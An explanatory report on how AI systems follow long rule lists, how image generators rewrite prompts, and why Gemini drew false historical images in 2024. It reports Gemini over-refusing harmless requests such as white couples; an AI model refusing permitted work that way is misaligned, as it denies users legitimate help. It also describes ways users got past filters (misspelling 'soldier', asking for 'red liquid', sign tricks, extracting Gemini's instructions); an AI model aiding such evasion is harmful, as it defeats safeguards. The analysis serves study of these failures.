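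Most published evidence on current commercial models in long conversations concerns harmful requests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that read each answer and adjusted their next message, and it counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, but this kind of test mainly measures what a model learned in training. To measure the system prompt's contribution, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 in its own app with the same model on the API without a system prompt. The app's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations, and Anthropic reports the same benefit for Mythos 5.1.

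### A prompt with many rules

Companies are tempted to add another line to the prompt after each new incident. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included every word on a list, which ranged from 10 words to 500. At 500, even the best model included only 68% of the words. The models tended to favour words near the top of the list. Kutomanov notes that as the list grew, reasoning models such as o3 stayed almost perfect up to a point and then lost accuracy quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily.

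This result is out of date for the newest models. The software company Arize reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The current models it tried included every word on a list of 500. GPT 5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

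Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow, however, because it applies to every answer and has no exceptions. Most safety rules apply only in certain situations, which the model must first recognise. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 conditional rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required specific text under a specific condition, and the test messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. As the number of rules grew, the pass rates of all five models approached zero, though the reasoning model o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o.

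Real prompts often contain many rules. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on real AI agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

### How small failure rates add up

A model can keep nearly every rule and still break at least one of them in most of its answers. In an invented example, a prompt has 50 rules, and the model keeps each of them 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of answers that keep all 50 is

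0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. To keep all 50 in 99% of answers, the model would have to keep each rule about 99.98% of the time. The same arithmetic helps to explain a study by Eliav that Kutomanov reviews, in which five models gave practically no answers free of violations once they had 80 rules. A model that kept each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time.

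Treating the failures as independent is a simplification. One confusing request may lead a model to break several rules at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer answers. Failures can also spread across more answers, if keeping one rule makes it harder to keep another. With a 99% rate for each of the 50 rules, the share of answers that break no rule could be anywhere from 50%, when no two failures fall in the same answer, to 99%, when all the rules always fail together.

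Models also follow some rules more reliably than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on single instructions ranged from 62% for one kind of character count to 100% for avoiding commas. These rates also tend to fall as a prompt gets longer, so a developer cannot test each rule alone and multiply the results to predict how often the model will follow them all. It is more reliable to run the complete prompt and count both the answers that break no rule and the violations of each rule. A dangerous answer should count for more than a formatting error.

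The choice of grader can greatly change the measured rate of compliance. Kutomanov reports that in the same experiments with ten instructions, 65.7% of answers counted as following all ten when a language model judged them, compared with 21.3% when a program checked each instruction.

### Two rules that conflict

Long prompts also tend to accumulate contradictions. Suppose an early line tells a model to answer every question about medicines, and a year later someone adds a line at the end telling it to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. Whoever added the new line probably expects it to replace the old one where they overlap.

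Models often do the opposite. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as different ways of writing the same field name, and changed where the instructions appeared but not their wording. When two conflicting lines were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23% to 63%. Inside the system prompt, they followed the second line at most 36% of the time. The pharmacist rule is more specific than the line it contradicts, so a model may treat it as an exception, but its author can't count on that.

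The same experiments show that putting an instruction in the system prompt doesn't guarantee it priority over later messages. When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the policy less than half the time. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. Laddha and colleagues also tried numbering the instructions by priority. Letting a model reason before it answered often helped, and raised Qwen3.5-9B's adherence to the numbers from 73% to 91%. But no model reliably reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. The study didn't include proprietary models, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

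At most 2.9% of the models' replies mentioned a conflict or hedged because of one, based on a count of telltale phrases. Developers therefore have to look for contradictions themselves, ideally each time they add a rule, and rewrite the older rule to include the exception. A prompt with 50 rules has 1,225 possible pairs, but most never apply to the same request, so testers can concentrate on the pairs that do and on the few cases where three or more rules apply at once. Those cases need separate tests because Laddha and colleagues found that a ranking worked out from pairs does not by itself predict which instruction a model will follow when more than two compete.

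## Building a rewriter for image requests

OpenAI turned to prompt rewriting for its image generators because requests for pictures leave out many details. Someone who asks for "a firefighter" doesn't specify sex, skin colour or age, but the image model has to draw a person with all three. It fills in these details from patterns in its training data. If most firefighters in that data are white men, most of the ones it draws will be too.

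A company's safety measures can add to the skew. OpenAI's filters against sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women from its training data. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material, which reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

### The words added to DALL·E 2 requests

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It was applied "at the system level" whenever a request described a person without giving a race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. OpenAI didn't give the underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

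The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon worked out part of it. They typed unfinished requests such as "person holding a sign that says". If the system added a word to the end, the image model would treat that word as the text of the sign. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* describes pictures in which the sign occasionally named a race or gender. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reports that researchers had noticed hints of covertly added words. These reports are good evidence that OpenAI was appending words to some requests, though they don't show how the system chose the requests or the words.

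The Daily Beast objected that the change did not address the root of the problem. Adding a word to a prompt corrects one picture but does not change the model, so the system has to catch every request that needs correcting. Almost two years later, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) still left open whether changing prompts would be enough or developers would have to fix the training data.

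### DALL·E 3's rewriter

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI moved from adding words to having ChatGPT rewrite the whole request. ChatGPT made three kinds of change to comply with policy:

- It removed the names of public figures. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach became one for "a political leader" doing the same.
- It described branded objects in generic terms.
- It gave specific characteristics to people whom the request had left vague. OpenAI calls this grounding.

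OpenAI tuned the third of these after a trial with early users, in which the people in the images were mostly white, young and female.

ChatGPT's rewrites could still describe a recognisable person after removing the name. It turned "Nelson Mandela" into "a well-respected elderly black politician", for example. The early version of DALL·E 3 also sometimes drew recognisable public figures whom nobody had named. OpenAI therefore added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and a classifier that checked finished images. It then tested 500 requests from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced a public figure. The other 36.5% ended in an acceptable picture, so rewriting kept public figures out in at most that share of cases.

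Describing one person in a prompt can also change how another looks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the description of the guitarist included "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian as well, but "African" had no such effect. To produce a varied group, a rewriter has to describe every member of it.

### A second rewriter that OpenAI left out

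OpenAI also tested having a second model revise ChatGPT's prompt before it reached DALL·E 3. Its evaluations of demographic bias checked whether the rewriting added race and gender to the requests that needed them, and in what proportions. The table shows the combined accuracy on several such tasks, with ChatGPT's rewriting instructions untuned and tuned.

| Second model | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
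|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The best version scored 16.3 points higher than the starting point. OpenAI released the version with tuned instructions and no second model, which scored only 3.2 points higher, and cited the trade-off between latency, performance and user experience. Adding a second model raised the score by 10 to 13 points wherever OpenAI tried it, while tuning the instructions raised it by 3 to 6. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT had to follow the rewriting rules along with all its other instructions, whereas the second model had only one task.

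OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that the released version mishandled 36% of requests. The comparison still shows how much accuracy a company may give up to keep a product fast and simple. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 roughly matched the larger GPT-4, which suggests that a small specialised model could have provided most of the gain with less delay.

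### The faults OpenAI found

Early versions of the rewriter often specified too much. They changed details the user had written, added people to scenes that had none, and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. In one rewritten prompt about a palace of tiny potato kings, the crowd of potato citizens included "a middle-aged Filipino man" and a young white woman with freckles.

Even a correct addition to a prompt can change unrelated parts of the image. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred scenery behind him changed too, so a user who liked the original park would have lost it.

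The rewriter could also fail to specify people when it should have. OpenAI found that a request for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people" could get past the diversity instructions. A builder therefore has two error rates to measure, much as with refusals: how often the rewriter changes requests it should leave alone, and how often it misses requests that need changing.

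### Requests that are already specific

A request can determine people's race and sex without mentioning either. The founding fathers were white men, but a rewriter that only looks for words such as "woman" or "Black" would wrongly treat their race and sex as unspecified. Google's Gemini failed on requests like this in early 2024.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test for this error. It uses requests for people who should look much the same in every image, and measures how often the images show the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o's image generator 97%. The test covers only requests that do not state demographic attributes. If a user states them, OpenAI expects the model to follow the user, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

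This suggests that a rewriter should follow the user's explicit words first, then whatever the subject implies, and apply the company's defaults only to details that neither settles. The second step is the hardest because it takes historical and cultural knowledge that a list of trigger words can't supply.

### Showing the new text and letting users opt out

Rewriting can improve a picture when the user has only a rough idea. The Boogu team's *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image model with a "thinking" version that expands the request before generating the image. The team's motto is that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". On one benchmark's English prompts, expanding the request raised the base model's overall score from 51.0 to 53.7 and its creativity score from 47.5 to 56.2.

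Rewriting may give worse results to a user who knows exactly what they want. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which 1,893 people each tried to copy a target image in at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its usual hidden rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the request unchanged. The researchers then measured how closely each result resembled the target.

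DALL·E 3 produced closer copies of existing images than DALL·E 2, but GPT-4's hidden prompt rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. About half of DALL·E 3's advantage came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the new model could do. Hidden rewriting makes this learning difficult, because users cannot see what GPT-4 changed. Copying an existing image is a demanding test, so the result applies to a designer who needs a particular layout but is weak evidence about people who welcome unexpected images.

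Showing users the rewritten text is an easy remedy that lets them see and correct details they never asked for. It matters even more when the rewriter enforces a policy, because users whose requests are silently changed may think that the model misunderstood them, when a refusal would at least have made clear that the request was unacceptable.

Telling the model not to rewrite a prompt doesn't always work. *DEsignBench* (2023), a study of DALL·E 3 for visual design, recommends asking ChatGPT to repeat a prompt exactly when the user wants to change only a few words between pictures. Jahani and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar hidden instruction, but it still rewrote some requests. A software setting that skips the rewriter would be reliable, but it should skip only the rewriting that improves pictures. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a forbidden image could also switch off the rewriting that enforces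 policy.

### Rewriting to remove harmful content

A rewriter can also turn a harmful request into an acceptable one, so that the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, built a system called VALOR that first decides whether to rewrite at all. In simplified form, its rule for a request p is

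F(p) = p, if the checks find no problem

F(p) = R(p, c), if they find a problem of type c

where R is a language model that rewrites the request under a system prompt written for that type of problem. The checks look for three types:

- Sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe content, which VALOR detects with a list of banned words and by comparing the request's meaning with known unsafe phrases.
- Harmless elements that become offensive together, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
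- Wording that an image model is likely to misread. Given "naked running is forbidden", it may draw the naked runner, because it has no good way to depict a prohibition.

If the finished image still fails a safety check, VALOR tries again with a phrase asking for an illustration style.

VALOR was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. On a set of requests likely to produce sexual images, it raised the share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7%. On ordinary photo captions, the pictures matched the text as well as before. The language models added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per request.

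The rewriter must be able to leave acceptable requests alone. In a test on socially inappropriate combinations, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable requests and missed 11.2% of the unacceptable ones. A version that rewrote everything missed none, but it also changed every acceptable request. The wording of the rewriting instructions can also damage acceptable requests. VALOR's system prompt for unsafe content bans words such as "zombie", "drug" and "suicide", so if a request for a suicide-prevention poster triggered this prompt, the rewriter would probably remove the poster's subject.

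Checking only the text has a further weakness, because acceptable words can produce unacceptable pictures. OpenAI's testers got round DALL·E 3's early filters by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore gave the rewriter the picture as well. Their system draws the original request, and a model that can read both text and images then either keeps the result or rewrites the request and draws it again, up to a set number of times. They trained this model with a reward for each picture i, given the original request p₀:

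R(p₀, i) = S(i) + β · A(p₀, i)

Here S is higher for safer pictures, A measures how well the picture matches the original request, and β sets how much that match counts. The model also received a bonus, α, for keeping a picture, so rewriting gave a higher expected reward only if the expected increase in R was more than α.

The table shows results on requests that tend to produce inappropriate images, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

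| Method | Inappropriate images | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | not given |
| Earlier rewriter that reads only text | 24% | 0.230 |
| Rewriter that sees the picture, one round | 18% | 0.233 |
| The same, up to three rounds | 13% | 0.212 |

One round of feedback made the pictures safer without weakening their match to the request, but further rounds began to lose what the user had asked for. The rewriter also replaced too many acceptable pictures. With one round allowed, it kept only 8% of the originals, although about half were acceptable by the researchers' own measure. A larger version of the rewriter kept 37%, and after three rounds 16% of its images were inappropriate, with a better match score of 0.239. Each extra round requires generating another picture, which is a substantial expense for a busy service.

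Both studies used automatic classifiers to judge safety. Jeon and colleagues also used one of these classifiers in training, though they checked their results with a different one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also much weaker than current image models, which may need less help interpreting requests.

### OpenAI's image safeguards since 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's built-in image generation. It described four safeguards, and rewriting was no longer among them. The chat model could refuse, classifiers could block a prompt, further checks could block a finished image, and younger users got stricter treatment. OpenAI also stopped trying to block all images of public figures, and instead allowed images of adults who had not opted out, subject to its other rules. OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*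 that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

Adding the chat model's refusals to the two kinds of blocking reduced policy violations but increased false refusals. On requests based on attacks by human testers, violations fell from 4.5% to 2.9% and false refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On requests meant to resemble real use, violations fell from 7.1% to 6.8% and false refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%.

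OpenAI also compared the two generators on requests such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", drawing each one 20 times.

| Requests for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| People classed as male | 86% | 79% |
| Requests that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Requests that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |

The DALL·E 3 column is disappointing for rewriting because nine in ten people came out white even though ChatGPT was apparently still writing the prompts. GPT-4o did better, but for 54% of requests all 20 pictures showed the same sex. OpenAI planned to reduce this by adding more diverse examples to later training, which would change the model's weights instead of its prompts. The measured skew also depends heavily on the requests. DALL·E 3's early users had mostly received pictures of women, while this test produced mostly men.

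Rewriting has partly moved into the model since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On requests designed to break the rules, 6.7% of its images violated policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. However, the checks on prompts and images caught 96.1% of the ordinary mode's violations and only 87.5% of the thinking mode's, perhaps because the remaining ones were harder to recognise. After those checks, 99.1% of outcomes were safe in the ordinary mode and 99.2% in the thinking mode, so the training made almost no difference to what users saw.

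For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released later in 2026, OpenAI uses language models to check each request against its policies before generation, and a reasoning model to monitor both the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not list rewriting among the safety layers. With the main version of the model, 1.09% of requests designed to break the rules gave the user a violating picture, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blocking mattered most for sexual requests, stopping 89.1% of them, while 90.4% of political requests produced an acceptable image without being blocked.

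## How Gemini came to draw false historical images in 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot it had until then called Bard. Within three weeks, users had shown that Gemini drew popes, the American founding fathers and German soldiers of 1943 as people of several races, and that it often refused to draw white people. Google switched off all images of people on February 22 and began to restore them only in late August. Most commentators blamed a prompt rewriter that added races to users' requests. Google did not mention one in its public explanation, so the evidence for it comes from users, journalists and anonymous employees.

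### From launch to return

The renamed app came out in some countries on February 8, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). On February 20, a user posted the images of German soldiers on X. According to a New York Times report republished by the Bangkok Post, Gemini refused his first request for a German soldier in 1943 but drew several when he misspelt "soldier" as "Solidier". A radio report on LAist adds that Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but accepted "1940s German soldier". So at least some of the blocking seems to have depended on particular words.

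Gemini often refused to draw white people. It drew Chinese couples and Black couples on request, but when asked for a white couple, it replied that it was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin tones".

Google responded in stages:

- On February 21, it said that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and promised further tuning, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*.
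- On February 22, it paused images of people and promised an improved version "soon", in a statement that Fortune (2024) reprinted.
- On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation.
- On February 27, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". His memo, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more thorough testing.

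The improved version took six months. On August 28, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, now using the newer Imagen 3 model, with early access for paying subscribers starting in English (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product misbehave. Google still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people, images of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It did not describe the technical improvements, so outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a prompt rewriter, removed one or relied on the new image model.

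### What Google said had gone wrong

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests it had wrongly classed as sensitive.

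The first fault explains the images of soldiers, and the second explains why Gemini refused to draw white couples. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Raghavan's post names the image model, Imagen 2, but does not explain what the tuning involved. In machine learning, tuning usually means further training, but it can also mean any adjustment, including a change to instructions. Krawczyk used the word for a repair that Google was making "immediately". That fits a change to instructions better than retraining, but the evidence is weak because companies often promise quick repairs before they know what a repair will involve.

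### The evidence for a rewriter

In some replies, Gemini described its pictures as diverse when the user had not asked for diversity. The Verge's report of February 21, which downes.ca reproduces, includes a screenshot of one such reply. The wording shows that the chatbot treated diversity as part of its task, but it doesn't reveal what text the image model received, because a chatbot's introduction can differ from the request it passes on.

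McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that about two weeks before the pause, an AI specialist named Peter Gostev published a prompt that made Gemini reveal its instructions for generating images. Gostev observed that Google explicitly added different ethnicities to users' requests. A chatbot can invent plausible instructions when asked for them, so one extraction proves little. But Gostev published his before the scandal, when neither he nor Gemini had news stories about diverse Nazis to draw on.

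Users also tried the sign trick that had exposed DALL·E 2's added words. One user reportedly asked for a historically accurate medieval English king with a sign, and the sign in the picture read "black african". This is the most direct of the public clues because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot wrote about itself. Image models do invent text for signs, but invented text is unlikely to name a race that contradicts the rest of the request. However, users reported only single cases, with no count of how often the trick failed.

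Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, produced historically plausible pictures when the reporter asked for people from medieval England. If the same image model draws medieval England correctly in one product and wrongly in another, the fault probably lies in the deployment layer. But the reporter tried only a few requests, and ImageFX may have had its own instructions.

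The only detailed description of the system comes from Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article in the openly partisan outlet Pirate Wires that relies on anonymous Google employees. They said that Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite requests. This model would turn a request for an auto mechanic into several descriptions, such as an Asian mechanic laughing and a Native American one in a hard hat. The image model then checked the rewritten prompts against the safety policy, drew the pictures and checked those too.

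According to the same employees, Google had trained the smaller model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on examples from a third model that followed several pages of diversity instructions. If so, "tuning" was an accurate word, and Raghavan's post and the rewriting explanation describe the same system. Google did not confirm any of this. Solana's hostility to the company is a reason to doubt his judgements more than the technical details, which match what users had already found by other means.

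Gemini therefore very likely used a prompt rewriter, though its exact rule remains unknown. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treated rewriting as a fact within a day of the pause. It also advertised an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about why Gemini rewrites prompts for diversity. That description of the interview was the newsletter's own, but it suggests the practice was hardly a secret.

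### Stated or settled

The pictures are what one would expect from a simple rule that varies people's race whenever a request doesn't state it. OpenAI had announced a similar rule for DALL·E 2. Such a rule checks whether the user has stated a race, when it should check whether anything in the request, including the historical setting, determines it. OpenAI had reported similar faults in DALL·E 3's rewriter months before Gemini's launch.

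| Request | Is race stated? | Is race settled? | Rule that checks what is stated | Rule that checks what is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter | No | No | Varies it | Varies it |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Yes | Yes, by the user's words | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| A German soldier in 1943 | No | Yes, almost entirely, by history | Varies it, wrongly | Leaves it alone |

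Both rules handle the firefighter and the veterinarian correctly. A team that tested only modern occupations and explicit descriptions could therefore conclude that the simpler rule worked. (Gemini's refusals of requests for white people, which Raghavan put down to excessive caution, are a separate fault that neither rule would produce.)

An invented calculation shows how badly the simpler rule fails on the soldier. Suppose a rewriter picks one of four racial groups at random for each picture, and the product shows four pictures. If everyone in the real historical group belonged to one of the four, the chance that all the pictures match is

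(1/4)⁴ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

On average, three of the four pictures would be wrong. Applying the rule less often would not solve the problem. If the rewriter picked a group at random for only one picture in ten and left the others correct, each picture would have a 7.5% chance of being wrong, and about 27% of four-picture sets would still contain at least one error.

The context of a prompt often implies a mix of people rather than a single correct answer. Brookings gives the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should show different mixes without excluding anyone. Its tests of DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 also show that whether a prompt triggers a mention of diversity can depend on arbitrary differences in wording. The hidden rewrite of "a group of rich people" began with "a diverse group", while the rewrite of "rich people" typically did not mention diversity.

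### Accuracy and variety as a trade-off

Some of the debate assumed that a company must give up accuracy to get variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove a version of this. They consider questions with k possible groups as answers. If a share a of a model's answers is correct, the evenness of its answers across the groups can be at most

g(a) = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

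Evenness is 1 when every group appears equally often and 0 when only one appears. With four groups, choosing at random gives an evenness of 1 and an accuracy of 25%. At 90% accuracy, evenness is at most about 0.31, and at 100% accuracy it is 0.

The limit applies only to answers to the same kind of question. A product that can tell a request for firefighters from a request for soldiers doesn't have to draw less varied firefighters to get the soldiers right. Huang and colleagues therefore test the two abilities separately. They use 19 official US statistics for questions of fact, and scenarios about individuals, such as a person likely to shoplift, for cases where a model should not assume a race or sex. DALL·E 3 did best of the four image models they tested.

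### Political bias, a crude repair or thin testing

Gemini's refusals to draw white couples supported critics who saw political bias, because a model that merely avoided the subject of race would have refused to draw Black and Chinese couples as well. Ben Thompson of Stratechery could understand some sensitivity about imagined scenes, but he objected that many of the images concerned actual history, and he accused Google of timidity. Former employees interviewed in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) blamed a culture that valued diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. Senator Lummis's office wrote to Google asking it to commit to putting factual accuracy before ideological viewpoints in training, and a US order on ideological bias in AI took up the same complaint in 2025.

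A bias of this kind can arise without anyone intending it. People who worry mainly about one kind of error will write rules against it and may not notice the opposite error. Google had reason to worry, because in 2015 its photo service labelled two Black people as gorillas. But a culture unique to Google can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse founding fathers, though critics could reply that the two companies share the same culture.

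Others thought Google had made a crude attempt to correct a real bias. When Brookings asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, every picture showed someone who appeared to be young, white and male. Platformer argued that a chatbot with users all over the world usually doesn't know what kind of person a user has in mind, so showing several kinds makes it more likely that one will suit. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, called the aim "not unreasonable" and thought Google had probably not foreseen the effect on images of historical figures. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, said the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's team had probably lacked the resources to do it in the time available.

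Insufficient testing is the explanation that fits the arithmetic best. Under the invented rule above, a single request for a historically uniform group would have exposed the fault 255 times out of 256. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "We definitely messed up on the image generation" and also blamed a lack of thorough testing. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told the radio programme on LAist that the company tests products extensively, but on employees "in the same bubble". Pichai promised changes to launches and testing, which also suggests that Google's leaders thought these had failed.

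Two accounts suggest that some staff did foresee problems, though the problems they describe are opposite. Solana's sources said that colleagues had warned the Gemini team before launch about too much diversity. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a WIRED investigation in which a former employee said testers had found that the request "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. The testers asked for more time and urged the product team to block all images of people. If both accounts are right, Google launched a correction for the skew its testers had found without properly checking whether it would overcorrect.

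### What a diversity instruction does to history

Google's pause kept researchers from testing Gemini itself, so Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of instruction on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each case includes a historical event, a type of participant, the groups that took part and the dominant group.

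GPT-4o proposed the events and participants from templates that varied the period, the culture and the dominant group. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence, which GPT-4o used to label each case. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of those labels correct.

For each case, the researchers asked for an image showing the faces of representative participants. They then added one of two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other added the condition that anyone could be such a participant irrespective of skin colour or race. For gender, they adapted both. A classifier sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups and two genders, and the researchers computed four scores:

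- *Dominant accuracy* measures whether the most common group in the picture is the one that was dominant in history.
- *Involved accuracy* is the share of groups for which the picture is right, either because it shows a group that took part or because it omits one that didn't.
- *Involved F1* uses the same comparison but also weighs wrongly added groups against missing ones.
- *Diversity divergence* is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in history, divided by the number of possible groups. Zero is ideal.

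If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven groups. Its involved accuracy is therefore 71%, and its diversity divergence is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. A picture showing only Black people would also have an involved accuracy of 71%, so this measure penalizes some glaring errors only lightly.

Without either instruction, DALL·E 3 had an involved accuracy of 64.90% and a divergence of 18.98% on race. The table shows the results when the researchers added each instruction, first alone and then with three possible remedies.

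| Added to the request | Involved accuracy, "diverse groups" | Involved accuracy, "irrespective of race" | Divergence, "diverse groups" | Divergence, "irrespective of race" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction alone | 56.63% | 56.39% | 28.44% | 31.01% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% | 21.08% | 23.51% |
| With facts a language model recalls | 66.09% | 60.89% | 21.95% | 26.28% |
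| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 69.46% | 14.95% | 14.40% |

The instructions lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, so the average picture was wrong about roughly 0.6 more of the seven groups. Averaged over both instructions, 54.7% of the race cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those also became less accurate. About a third of all race cases therefore became both more diverse and less accurate.

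A short diversity instruction can therefore cause Gemini's kind of error in another company's model, which makes the rewriting explanation more plausible. But even without the instruction, DALL·E 3 showed about 1.3 groups too many per picture, possibly because OpenAI's API rewrites DALL·E 3 requests by default.

The most effective remedy was to have a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and add what it learned to the image request. This raised accuracy above the original level even with the diversity instruction in place. Having the model reason without the passages was less reliable. In some cases it correctly concluded that only men had taken part, then followed the diversity instruction by planning how to change this.

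The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests, because the remedy searches Wikipedia with the same method that produced the benchmark's labels. A gap or error in Wikipedia would affect both and go unnoticed. Retrieval also makes the request longer, and Stable Diffusion failed to produce meaningful pictures from the longer requests. A product would need time for a search before each historical picture and an image model that can follow detailed instructions.

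The gender results need more caution. DALL·E 3's four gender scores under the "diverse groups" instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. These suspect scores also affect the paper's best-known figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from real diversity levels, which equals the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3. The two for race are 50% and 63%. The two for gender are much larger, at 305% and 309%, because divergence started at only 5.22%, and the 309% comes from the suspect scores. The race results do not depend on those scores.

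### Later image models

By 2025, most image models showed too little diversity rather than too much. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them, including Imagen 3, DALL·E 3 and Adobe's Firefly, with 60 types of person. Twenty of these, such as a farmer, could be any race or gender. For the other 40, such as a pope or a samurai, either race or gender was fixed. They generated 100 images for each type and measured precision, the share of groups shown that were appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate groups that were shown.

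Nearly all the models had high precision, so they rarely put the wrong people in settled roles. Most had low recall, so they drew a narrow range of people in open roles. Firefly had the best recall but added inappropriate groups more often than the other models. Imagen 3's results suggest that Google's newer image model did not itself over-diversify, though they don't show how Gemini's complete system behaved after August 2024. GPT-4o's high score on OpenAI's own test of such requests suggests that it didn't over-diversify either.

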